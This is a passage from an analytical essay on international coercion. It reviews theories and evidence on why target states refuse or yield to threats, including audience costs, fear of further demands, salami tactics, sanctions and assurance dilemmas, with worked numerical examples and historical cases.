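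The target's leader gets a private benefit from refusing, such as the prestige of a weapons programme. An ordinary citizen gets no such benefit and would rather settle if the coercer is benign. If the coercer is hostile, it would exploit the concession, so both would rather refuse. The leader knows which kind of coercer the country faces, but the citizen has to guess. The citizen can leave the decision to the leader or join an uprising that, if it succeeds, makes the country comply.

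Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30% chance that the coercer is hostile. Complying with a hostile coercer is worth −10 to her, settling with a benign one is worth 2, and continued sanctions are worth −4. A successful uprising would lead the country to comply with either type, so it is worth −1.6 to her on average (0.3 × −10 + 0.7 × 2). If her leader stays in power, he will refuse a hostile coercer, and she expects him to settle with a benign one only 40% of the time. The country would then settle in 28% of cases and suffer sanctions in the other 72%, which is worth −2.32 to her, so she prefers the uprising. If she comes to think the chance of a hostile coercer is 50%, the uprising is worth −4 and keeping her leader −2.8. She then supports him, although the sanctions hurt her as much as before.

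Sanctions aimed at the leader personally can have the same effect. If they make him likely to settle with a benign coercer 70% of the time, a citizen who still puts the chance of hostility at 30% gets −1.06 from leaving him in charge, which is better than the −1.6 from an uprising. She trusts him more because he has less to gain from holding out. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with the German bombing of Buckingham Palace, which made the royal family more popular in the bombed districts of London, and with the prime minister of Rhodesia, who cycled to work under British sanctions. A coercer should therefore limit the pressure on the elite if it wants an uprising, and spare the population if it wants to persuade the leader.

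In the model, a strong coercer faces a weak target that could be ruined by trusting the wrong state. Citizens of a large nuclear power have less reason to fear such ruin. Domestic politics in the model can also push a leader towards yielding. When citizens believe the coercer is benign and their leader is refusing for his own benefit, they punish him for standing firm, and a becomes negative.

Real rallies in support for a leader are often short. President Carter's approval rose from 32% just before Iranian students seized American diplomats in Tehran in November 1979 to 61% in early December. By January, 58% of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action. Public support in a crisis may therefore depend on the leader being seen to resist. In November 2025, China put pressure on Japan over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's position on Taiwan. IPP, a Chinese policy institute with no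 obvious reason to flatter Takaichi, concluded that many Japanese directed their anger at the outside threat and came to support her tough stance. It also observed that her approval ratings depended mostly on the economy.

### Evidence on leaders who give way

Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, argue that anger at a foreign power does not always help a leader. Governments often denounce foreign actions as provocations, which gives the public reason to expect a tough response. In two survey experiments in China and a comparison built around real American naval patrols in the South China Sea, incidents that people saw as provocative increased their disapproval of a government that failed to act. This held for remembered or exaggerated incidents as well as real ones.

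This is closer to a target's position than Tomz's experiment, because the Chinese government is responding to another state's pressure and need not have threatened anyone itself. But the patrols came with no ultimatum, and doing nothing about a patrol is less of a submission than handing something over. Quek and Johnston study something closer to a compellent demand in *Can China Back Down?* (2018), where American military threats made it harder for Chinese leaders to retreat.

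Evidence from Japan is similar. Nguyen Cao (2025), in *To war or not to war*, asked 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021 to imagine that China had occupied one of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. In the scenario, the Japanese government first took a tough stance and then backed down. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who heard no reason for the retreat rated the government at −0.52 on average. The average was −0.17 if the government explained that China was threatening war, and −0.07 if it stressed how many people would die in retaking the island. Pointing to the economic cost did not improve the rating.

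Even the better ratings are negative, so leaders have some reason to fear yielding. But every group read about the tough stance, the lost island and the retreat together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the disapproval each one caused. Comparing a government that had defied China with one that had stayed quiet would have shown whether public defiance increases disapproval of yielding. Also, China seized the island in the story instead of demanding it, which Sechser would not count as compellence.

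*Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago, 2024) used experiments in Japan, based on its dispute with China, to study how a leader who backs down appears at home and abroad. Some justifications for a retreat reduced both the domestic cost and the damage that people at home thought it did to the country's reputation, but they generally did not repair that reputation among outsiders. In the model, a good excuse can lower *a* while leaving *f* about as high as before.

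Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether public opinion constrained a leader or gave him a pretext. When President Trump threatened tariffs in 2018, the Chinese government asked the public how it should respond, then retaliated and said public opinion was on its side, according to *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023). The government might have done the same if it had already decided to retaliate.

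### The critics

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for the process Fearon described and found hardly any sign of it. They looked above all for cases in which a public that had opposed using force later punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use it, but they found no clear case.

Leaders avoid threats that bind them. A study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left the time and place open. If they later wanted to retreat, they could say that the opponent had not quite done what the threat covered, or that some milder step had already fulfilled it. A target's leader can be just as vague when he defies a demand, which would limit the part of his punishment at home that comes from breaking his word.

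Snyder and Borghard also argue that people care more about what a policy achieves than about whether the leader is consistent. Carter suffered politically over Iran, but most Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, months before he threatened force to free the hostages. In the 1898 dispute between Britain and France over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British prime minister seemed to make it harder for himself to back down by publishing his diplomatic letters, but the public and much of his cabinet had already been demanding a hard line.

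The Suez crisis is their clearest case. In October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back from the canal and accept their troops there. Egypt refused, and after a few days of fighting the two governments stopped and withdrew. Only 37% of the British public had approved of military action, and 44% thought it wrong. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of his health, although some Conservative hawks may have pushed him, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

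Foreign leaders do not seem to reason as the theory requires either. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, watched films of a huge antiwar rally in London and gave up his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He was following British politics, but he learned from it that many voters opposed the policy. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg reported finding no evidence of audience costs in about a dozen great power crises, according to Wikipedia's article *Audience cost*. Takei and colleagues cite his evidence that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously during the missile crisis. Their own respondents expected a bluffing leader to lose support, but only after a survey asked them about it.

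Defenders of the theory reply that historians don't see most punishments because of the selection problem. Snyder and Borghard partly accept this, but point out that leaders sometimes bluff, as at Suez, and that a threat can commit a leader only if he risks punishment. They also suspect that Tomz's survey made the broken threat far more noticeable than news coverage would. I think the critics have the stronger argument about coercers.

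The critics doubt that leaders face extra punishment for breaking a public vow. Their case is weaker against the idea that a target state's leader is punished for yielding at all. Snyder and Borghard, who are among the critics, found that publics care about national honour and resolve whether or not their leader has made a threat. Schelling made the same point about the game of chicken: someone who is publicly challenged to play and declines has already lost. A leader can therefore be punished for giving in to a demand without ever having defied it.

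Suez also shows that a leader can yield and lose little support at home. Britain stopped fighting because the United States threatened to cut off its access to dollars and credit, so Eden's government was a target of coercion as well as a coercer. In December, 53% of the British public said it was right to accept the ceasefire, and 34% said the operation should have continued. The *Guardian* remarked that the government had gained credit for stopping a war. Many voters may not have thought of the ceasefire as giving in to Washington, and most had never been keen on the operation Eden gave up.

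If voters punish a leader mainly for losing something they value, part of that punishment reflects the worth of the thing itself, which x already includes. Only anger beyond the loss itself belongs in a. None of these experiments separates the two, because none compares a leader who gives something up under threat with one who gives up the same thing freely.

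## The view that yielding invites further demands

A government that feels no humiliation and has nothing to fear from its own public may still refuse a demand because it expects another to follow. A coercer could remove the expected loss from further demands, f, by promising to stop after one concession, but only if the target believed the promise.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A coercer can hardly prove in advance that it won't demand more once the target yields, which Schelling called the "second mile", though *The Art of Commitment* allows one exception, for a state with a long record of keeping its word. Schelling also saw that a coercer may not know where it will stop. Surprises and opportunities during a campaign of pressure can tempt it to change its aims, so it may sincerely promise to stop and later make further demands.

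Some coercers start small to see how the target responds. Schelling described a driver who creeps up to a car that blocks his way and nudges its fender, breaking a few lights. He can keep nudging if the other driver gives way, or stop if not, having lost very little. A target that suspects this kind of coercer has good reason to treat the first small demand as a test.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so. A strong state can carry out its threat, but little would prevent it from making another one. As a remedy, the article proposes that powerful states build a reputation for restraint. In the model of yielding, strength raises both L and f.

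Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why states find it easier to show resolve than restraint. Risking a war over an island is fairly good evidence of resolve, because a government that cared little about the island would hesitate. Good behavior is weaker evidence of restraint, because a government that plans to demand more once it is stronger has good reason to behave well until then. Gestures of restraint can also leave an honest state more exposed to attack, so honest states avoid them too. Yoder adds that states in a dispute have reason to pretend to want more than they do. A coercer that has done this will struggle to persuade the target that it would be content with less.

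According to Yoder, assurances matter when meeting the demand would shift the balance of power and the target is unsure how much more the coercer wants. The coercer's aims must also be modest enough that it would rather limit itself than fight.

### What the coercer learns

A coercer that gets what it demanded learns that the target gives way under this kind of pressure, which it could only guess before. In 1939 Stalin's negotiators pointed at a map and asked the Finns whether they would give up this island or that one. According to Sechser, the Finns saw that the question was meant to find out what they would yield, and they refused to go along.

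Keeping a concession secret may spare the target's leader humiliation and trouble at home, but it does not stop the coercer from demanding more, because the coercer knows that the target yielded.

In the earlier example, the target would lose 6 by meeting a demand (x) and 10 by refusing (L). Suppose that h and a are both zero. In each later round, the coercer may make another demand that would also mean a loss of 6 for the target. The target estimates the chance of this at 30% per round if it refuses now and 80% if it yields. Yielding therefore adds 3 to its expected loss in each later round (0.5 × 6). The target cares less about distant losses, so it multiplies each loss by 0.9 for every round before it occurs.

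| Later rounds the target expects | f | x + f | Decision when L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | Yields |
| One | 2.7 | 8.7 | Yields |
| Two | 5.1 | 11.1 | Refuses |
| Three | 7.3 | 13.3 | Refuses |

The demand and the threat are the same in every row, but the target's decision depends on how long it expects to keep dealing with this coercer. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) makes a similar argument and finds that, across more than 200 threats, coercers with limited ability to make new challenges succeeded more often.

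The result also depends on the gap between 30% and 80%, and much of the disagreement about f is about the size of that gap. If a coercer learns nothing from one concession, there is no gap and f is zero. The coercer's promise to stop could also be enough even if the target only half believed it. With three later rounds, the target would yield if it put the chance of another demand after yielding at 57% or less.

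Resistance may make later demands smaller instead of preventing them. In Sechser's bargaining model, a coercer that thinks its target is resolute demands less because it wants to avoid a war. He concludes that coercion may succeed more often against resolute targets. A state with a reputation for resolve might therefore give in quite often, but only to modest demands.

### What other states learn

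The political scientist Daniel Treisman recalls in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, British leaders argued that they had to respond with force to deter attacks on Gibraltar and Hong Kong. They worried about what states other than Argentina would conclude if Britain yielded.

Economists have studied this worry through the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens one, the store can start a price war, which hurts both of them, or share the market, which costs the store less. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market whatever it did before. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival. The same reasoning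 applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. A perfectly rational store therefore never fights, and every rival opens a shop. This is a paradox because it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved the puzzle by assuming that the rivals see a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than share. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would prove that it is not tough.

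Even a very small chance that the store is tough can deter rivals. Suppose the rivals put that chance at 1%, and each would gain as much from opening unopposed as it would lose in a price war. Suppose also that the store gains more from keeping a rival out than it loses in a price war. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a rival stays out if the chance that the store is tough is above ½ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including the rival's own. With seven towns left, ½ⁿ is about 0.8%, so the first 14 rivals stay out. With six left, it is about 1.6%, so the next rival opens a shop.

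A state in the store's position would lose its reputation by yielding once, and every other potential coercer would then expect it to yield again. The loss is greater if the state faces many future disputes, which suggests that a great power with worldwide commitments has more to lose than a small state with one difficult neighbour.

The comparison is rough. In the puzzle, rivals see everything the store has done and all the towns are alike, whereas the stakes in disputes between states vary greatly. Treisman cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who pointed out that a country may retreat because holding on to something minor would do it enormous harm. Other states then have little reason to expect it to retreat over something important. If a target keeps a concession secret, other states also cannot learn from it, though the coercer still can.

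### When the concession itself weakens the target

Some concessions make the next demand harder to resist even if nobody learns anything from them. Suppose a coercer demands border forts worth only 2 to the target, which would lose 10 by refusing. Without the forts, the target would lose 20 by refusing the next demand. If the coercer is sure to return and demand as much as it can get, it will get 20 instead of 10. Multiplying the extra 10 by a discount factor of 0.9 gives f, the future loss from conceding, a value of 9. The target would lose 11 in all by giving up the forts but only 10 by refusing, so it refuses.

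Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that face this problem repeatedly. In each round, one state takes a share of the territory, and the other accepts the new division or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. Both sides know everything relevant about each other, so reputation plays no part.

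Fearon found that "salami tactics", in which a state makes a series of small demands, usually work, even though each loss makes the weaker state's next loss more likely. The state making the demands keeps each one just small enough that the weaker state would rather concede than go to war.

For example, suppose war would harm the defender as much as losing the use of all the territory for one round, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the discount factor is again 0.9. If territory had no effect on military strength, the taker could take an extra 10% at once and would then have to stop. Because territory does affect strength, the defender resists more stubbornly, and the taker can get only 1% in each round. After ten rounds it has taken the same 10%, and it continues until the defender has nothing left.

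Concessions lead to a stable division when losing a little territory hardly changes the odds in a war, but the smaller state gradually loses nearly everything when a small loss changes those odds a great deal.

Slicing fails if the thing in dispute cannot be divided, or if a small piece of it brings a sudden jump in military strength. Fearon gives the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, as an example of such territory. Both sides would be better off without a war, so the coercer would like to promise not to exploit its new advantage. But it cannot bind itself to that promise, so the target may prefer to fight while it still can. In Fearon's model this leads to war only if one side already prefers fighting to living with the existing division. Powell (2006) traces such conflicts to the same basic mechanism as preventive wars, and gives Czechoslovakia's fate in the 1938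 Munich crisis as an example.

This argument could hold even if states paid little attention to each other's reputations, and keeping the concession secret would not help the target. But it applies only to demands for things that affect later disputes. It does not cover demands for an apology or a prisoner's release, because a state is no weaker after meeting them.

### Why strong coercers may offer too little

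Fear of further demands does not by itself explain why coercion fails, because a coercer that knows about the fear can allow for it. In the bargaining model in *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), the coercer can offset the target's loss of reputation with a side payment or a smaller demand, and then even a target that cares about its reputation will give in.

With three later rounds, the target in the earlier example would lose 13.3 by yielding and 10 by refusing. A side payment worth a little over 3.3 would change its decision, and so would a small enough demand. If later demands were the same size as the first, a demand worth 4.5 would reduce f to about 5.5, making the total loss from yielding about 10, the same as the loss from refusing.

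Sechser argues that strong coercers are more likely to underestimate how much a target would lose by gaining a reputation for yielding, so they offer too little compensation. A strong state might know that it will stop after one concession, while the target sees a neighbour that could demand more at any time. If the coercer assumes that the target is worried about only one later round, it calculates that the target would lose 8.7 by yielding, expects it to comply, and is surprised when it refuses. Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939.

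Either this mistake or the deliberate gamble in his later bargaining model could explain why coercers that outspent their targets did worse. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether the refusals surprised the coercers.

A target that doubts the coercer's promise to stop making demands will also doubt a promise of a side payment later, so the coercer may have to pay before the target complies or at the same time. A smaller demand avoids this problem, though the target may still suspect that it is the first in a series of small demands.

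### Sanctions on allies and adversaries

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, applied similar reasoning to economic pressure. He argued that expecting more conflict makes the coercer keener to impose sanctions, because it will accept losses of its own to weaken a rival or look tough. It also makes the target less willing to concede, because a concession is a "double blow" in which the target loses something now and gives the coercer more leverage later. Drezner counts both the damage to the target's reputation and the coercer's material gain as reasons not to concede.

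His predictions also depend on how much more the sanctions hurt the target than the coercer.

| Difference in what sanctions cost the two sides | Few later conflicts expected | Many later conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small | Coercer does not try | Minor concessions |

Adversaries should therefore sanction each other more often than allies do, but gain less from it. In the worked example, sanctions would cost either target 10, but an ally that expects one later dispute would yield, while an adversary that expects three would refuse.

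Comparing all sanctions on allies with all sanctions on adversaries would exaggerate this effect. Coercers pressure allies only when the target has much more to lose, so L tends to be higher in those cases. The fairer comparison is within the top row of the table, where the predicted difference is between significant and moderate concessions.

Drezner opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half of its pre-war national product, yet it did not withdraw. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the election of June 1992, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze that August.

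The contrast is weak evidence that expectations of conflict made the difference. Giving up Kuwait was a much larger concession than halting new settlement building. Israel was also just as much an American ally under Shamir, who refused, as under Rabin, who may simply have cared less about the settlements. Drezner also used statistical tests and other case studies, including American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South and North Korea. The two Koreas are a closer comparison, because the United States wanted much the same thing from an ally and an adversary. But South Korea depended on American protection, so it had more to lose by refusing.

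The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* uses the same argument to explain why American economic pressure on Iran, Iraq, Cuba, China and North Korea has generally failed. It suggests that adversaries often prefer an economic loss now to a political one later.

### Giving way to save strength

Treisman replies that a state with limited resources cannot resist everyone. If it fights one rival, it may protect its reputation but use up the troops and money it needs against the next. In his models, giving way in the first dispute can be the only rational choice, for example when fighting would cause heavy losses. If even a tough state would give way in that situation, other states learn nothing about a state's toughness from seeing it give way.

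Contrary to what most people would expect, Treisman finds that a state should save its strength for its next rival if that rival is likely to be aggressive, and that fighting to build a reputation makes sense only when later challengers are not too eager for war.

The worked example put the chance of another demand after a refusal at 30%, assuming that refusing leaves the target as strong as before. Suppose instead that resisting would exhaust the target and tempt other states, raising the chance to 60%. Yielding would then add only 20 percentage points to the risk in each round. The three-round value of f falls from 7.3 to 2.9, so the target yields.

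Treisman's main example is Britain's treatment of the United States. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland warned Britain not to occupy territory that both Venezuela and British Guiana claimed. In 1898 and 1899 the United States threatened to break a treaty with Britain and build a canal across Central America. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada. Britain backed down each time. The *Saturday Review*, a British newspaper, warned that "perpetual surrender only means further demands". But Britain was more worried about France and Russia, and during the Boer War it had up to 300,000 troops in South Africa.

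France does not seem to have concluded that Britain was weak. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in 1898, the Royal Navy prepared for war and France gave way. This is good evidence that other states do not always draw the conclusion the chain-store model predicts.

The case is less reassuring about the coercer itself. The United States made three demands in seven years, roughly as the *Saturday Review* had predicted. However, Treisman cites the political scientist Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that yielding on one issue led to harsher demands on another. The canal and the Alaskan border would probably have caused disputes in any case.

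Spain under Philip IV did the opposite. From 1618 its ministers put prestige first, and one of them, the Count-Duke of Olivares, warned that losing Milan, Flanders or Germany would bring down the rest of the empire. Spain fought in Bohemia, Italy and the Netherlands, but this did not deter the Dutch. While Spain was fighting in Italy, funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured a Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

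Treisman presents these cases as illustrations, not tests. Plague, drought and economic depression also weakened Spain, and Britain may have been lucky that the rival it appeased later became a friend.

His argument works best when the concession does not make the rival much stronger. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, proposed spending less on defending the empire, and even ceasing to defend the naval base at Singapore, to build an air force that could deter Germany. His colleagues rejected the plan. Four years later, as prime minister, he gave way to Germany over Czechoslovakia. Britain avoided an immediate war and gained time to rearm, but Germany gained the Czech border fortifications.

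## The view that the costs of yielding are secondary

Many refusals make sense even if the target would lose nothing by yielding beyond the thing demanded (k = 0), because x can be larger than L. Sceptics have some reason to think k is small. Critics of audience costs doubt that leaders suffer much at home for backing down, and Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that states judge one another mainly by past conduct. If k is small, something else must explain why weak states so often defy the United States, and three books offer different explanations. Phil Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), blames the size of the demand. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Cheap Threats* (2016), blames threats that show too little resolve. Reid Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), thinks targets expect punishment even if they comply.

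In the model, Haun's answer corresponds to a high x, and the other two correspond to a low L. L may be low because the target doubts the coercer's staying power and so expects little harm, or because it expects a great deal of harm that compliance would not remove.

### Demands that threaten survival

Haun studied 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders chose coercion in 23 of them. The targets resisted in about half of the 23, and about half of those disputes ended only with a war. Threats without any use of force failed in 13 of 19 attempts.

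Haun argues that weak states resist when complying would endanger the state or its government. Few governments will give up part of the homeland or let foreigners choose their successors. Days before the invasion of 2003, Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, rejected an American demand that he leave the country.

Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 and a coercer demands that he leave. If he refuses, there will be a war that he has a 90% chance of losing, and losing it would remove him from power. His expected loss from refusing, L, is then 90 plus any other harm the war does him. Yielding loses him the full 100, so he refuses unless that other harm comes to at least 10, and a ruler in a bunker while others fight may not feel it that strongly. A stronger coercer can raise the 90 only to 100, so more military power hardly helps.

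Strong states have reason to demand a lot, because they will accept a deal only if it gives them nearly as much as they could take by force. In Sechser's bargaining model, some deal is always better for both sides than war, because both lose something by fighting. Haun's argument works only if survival is an exception to this, because a government can't concede part of its survival.

Some American leaders did not want the target to comply. By January 1991, President George H. W. Bush had already borne the political burden of preparing for war, and his worst case was an Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait that left Saddam's army intact. In February, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to leave within 21 days. Bush gave it 48 hours, which would have forced it to abandon its heavy weapons. Haun counts coercion as a failure when the United States abandoned it for brute force, which happened in five of the 12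 cases since the Cold War. Those failures are weak evidence about why targets resist.

Kosovo is an awkward case for Haun, as he acknowledges. Serbia gave up the province in 1999 after 78 days of NATO bombing, although it could still have resisted. He explains that the expected economic damage had come to outweigh the political value of keeping Kosovo. That is plausible, but it means that the threat of enough economic damage can make a state give up even homeland territory.

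Haun also relies on k more than his emphasis on survival suggests. He writes that Saddam was willing to leave Kuwait in good order but not to accept the humiliation of a hasty retreat, which could have set off a revolt. In the model, those fears are h and a. Iraqi Shia and Kurds did revolt after Iraq's military defeat, but this doesn't show what a peaceful withdrawal would have led to. Haun adds that weak leaders sometimes provoke a limited American attack so that rivals at home see them resist before they give in. His survival argument therefore overlaps with the explanation based on fear of punishment at home, but competes with the one based on fear of further demands, which he thinks explains less.

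### Threats that cost too little

Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that a threat that is easy to make or carry out tells the target nothing about how much the threatening state cares, because a state that hardly cares about a dispute will make it as readily as one that cares a great deal. Since late in the Cold War, the United States has relied on volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money, which make it easy for its leaders to use limited force. Targets believe that the United States will bomb them, but they gamble that it will soon lose interest.

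Suppose the target would lose 20 in a long war and 4 in a short bombing campaign, and thinks the two equally likely if it refuses a demand. Its expected loss from refusing, L, is 12, so it won't give up something worth 14. Now suppose a coercer willing to fight a long war would always make the threat, but the threat is burdensome enough that an unwilling one would make it only a quarter of the time. A target that receives this threat puts the chance of a long war at 80%. L rises to 16.8, and the target complies.

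Pfundstein Chamberlain found that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. But these figures come from only 19 cases, as Sechser notes in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of her book, and the difference could easily be due to chance. He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes:

- In 1953 the United States supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, but there is no evidence that the threat reached Beijing.
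- In 1970 Syrian tanks withdrew from Jordan because of breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, in Sechser's view, and not because of American ships. (Haun counts this case as a success too.)
- After the American bombing of December 1972, North Vietnam signed almost the same agreement that it had accepted three months earlier.

Without these three, the Cold War rate falls to 27%.

Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a state will use force if force is cheap for it. He answers that bombing is cheap but a long ground war is still very expensive. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, and its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, concluded that he did not face a ground war with the United States. On this reading, L was low because the United States really was unwilling to do more. A costlier threat would then have been a bluff, and it could have worked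 only if Qaddafi had believed it.

Sechser's own dataset gives the signalling argument some support, since coercers did much better when they displayed force. But states that display force may also care more about the dispute, which would make them more dangerous to defy even without the display.

### Punishment whether or not the target complies

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, puts the success rate of American threats at 18%, 29% or 31%, depending on the counting method. Pauly thinks many of the targets believed the threats but doubted the assurance that they would not be punished if they complied.

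To put this in the model, let H be the harm threatened, r the chance of suffering it after refusing, and q the chance of suffering it after complying. Then

L = (r − q) × H.

Suppose H is 20, r is 70% and q is 10%. Then L is 12, so a target that would lose 9 by complying gives in. Now suppose the coercer strengthens its threat by recruiting allies and having its legislature write the sanctions into law. Punishment for refusing becomes almost certain, so r rises to 90%. But the coercer can no longer easily call off the sanctions even if the target complies, so q rises to 50%. L falls to 8, and the target refuses. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.

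A coercer that never wanted a settlement may punish a target even after it complies. A sincere coercer can do so as well, because its allies or legislature may want more than it does, or because it may lose control of its own forces. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and had the aircraft made ready. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid arrived too late.

When a coercer uses the same sanctions to back several demands, the target may expect them to continue even if it yields on one. South African leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. In the 1990s Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions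 without inspectors". By contrast, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly applies the argument to the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet archives indicate that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba without the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because few concessions have been as visible as the Soviet withdrawal, and Khrushchev was ready to make it once he had a promise he believed. However, the promise also let him claim that he had saved Cuba, so it may have lowered k as well as raising L.

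States sometimes make partial concessions without assurance. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that Iran only moved the programme underground and into activities that were easier to deny. In the formula, a severe enough threat makes H so big that L can be large even when r and q are close together.

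### Why this is easy to confuse with the fear of new demands

The fear of new demands, f, adds to the cost of yielding. A target with Pauly's fear thinks it will receive the punishment already threatened whether or not it yields, so it has less to gain by yielding.

Either fear can exist without the other. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, called for air strikes even once the crew was free, as a warning to others. He wanted nothing more from Cambodia, so this was punishment without a new demand. Conversely, if a coercer permanently lifts its sanctions before the target has done anything, the target no longer has to fear that those sanctions will continue, but it may still expect a new demand backed by a different threat.

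In case histories, the belief that punishment will continue despite concessions tends to appear together with the fear of further demands, because a coercer that keeps up its punishment usually gives a new reason for it. In August 1941 Japan offered concessions to end the American oil embargo. President Roosevelt responded on 3 September with two more conditions, and on 26 November his government added ten. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* presents this as a case in which Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did. One could equally conclude that each concession had brought a new demand. A Japanese leader who said that the Americans would never be satisfied could have meant either.

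Pauly's best evidence that the fears differ is that Iraq and Libya both made concessions after learning how much their coercers already knew about their secret weapons programmes. If they had mainly feared a reputation for giving way, learning this should not have mattered, since they would be seen to yield in any case. This is a fair argument against the reputational part of f, but it does not rule out the rest, because revealing a hidden programme can also prompt new demands.

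### An experiment on threats and assurances

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also tested its claims about power and restraint in a survey experiment. In March 2018 Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands. If the United States refuses, China will harass American patrols to push them out of nearby waters.

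The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the area, and whether China had kept to its 2020 settlement of an island dispute with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam to change it. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer.

| What respondents were asked | China is stronger | China kept its past deal |
|---|---|---|
| Would China carry out its threat if refused? (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
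| Would China hold back if the United States complied? (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| How firmly should the United States resist? (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

China's past restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, without making its threat less believable. China's strength also made them less willing to resist, because it increased the credibility of the threat about twice as much as it reduced the credibility of the assurance. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that strength is a handicap overall. Among the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a degree, whom the researchers treated as closer to policymakers, restraint reduced willingness to resist more (−0.39), and strength had no clear effect on it.

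These results count against any theory in which only the demand and the credibility of the threat matter. They support Pauly fairly directly, because the researchers asked whether China would keep pressuring American forces even after getting the islands. But respondents learned about China's restraint from a story about further demands on Vietnam, so they may have had such demands in mind. Cebul and his co-authors doubt that targets refuse in order to build a reputation. They think a target refuses when it expects intolerable demands whatever it does.

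The experiment cannot show that humiliation or punishment at home is unimportant, because the researchers never varied how visible compliance would be. American respondents may also have felt less humiliated than they would over their own territory, since Japan stood to lose the islands.

### When the target has alternatives

The three books mostly concern American pressure on weak and fairly isolated states. In *Contra Schelling* (2025), Brantly Womack asks why coercion might also work less well on states with many trading partners, including large ones. He compares coercion to gunpowder, which needs compression to explode. A threat to cut off trade does less harm if the target can trade with others. If losing a market would cost the target 10 but it can replace 60% of the sales, its loss, L, is only 4.

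Womack's example is American tariffs on China. During the first Trump administration, China could respond mildly because it could still reach American buyers through third countries. The second administration's general tariffs left fewer such routes, but China exports less than half as much to the United States as to the rest of Pacific Asia. The tariffs also hurt the American economy. When each side depends on the other, the coercer has to weigh its own losses, which makes its threat less believable and lowers L again.

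He adds that sanctions become less effective with use. The target and other states watching look for other suppliers and customers, so the next threat does less harm. They may also trust the coercer less in other dealings. Vietnam has signed partnerships with the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and Australia, partly so that none of them can put too much pressure on it.

*Contra Schelling* is an interpretive essay and does not test these claims against a set of threats. Its longest example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is mostly evidence about what happens after a state uses force. Mutual dependence also doesn't protect a target from losing something that only the coercer can supply, and Womack accepts that the United States is still central to finance and data. He is not entirely sceptical about k either, since he thinks states exposed to a great power become more protective of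 their autonomy, which would make submission worse for them.

### What each explanation predicts

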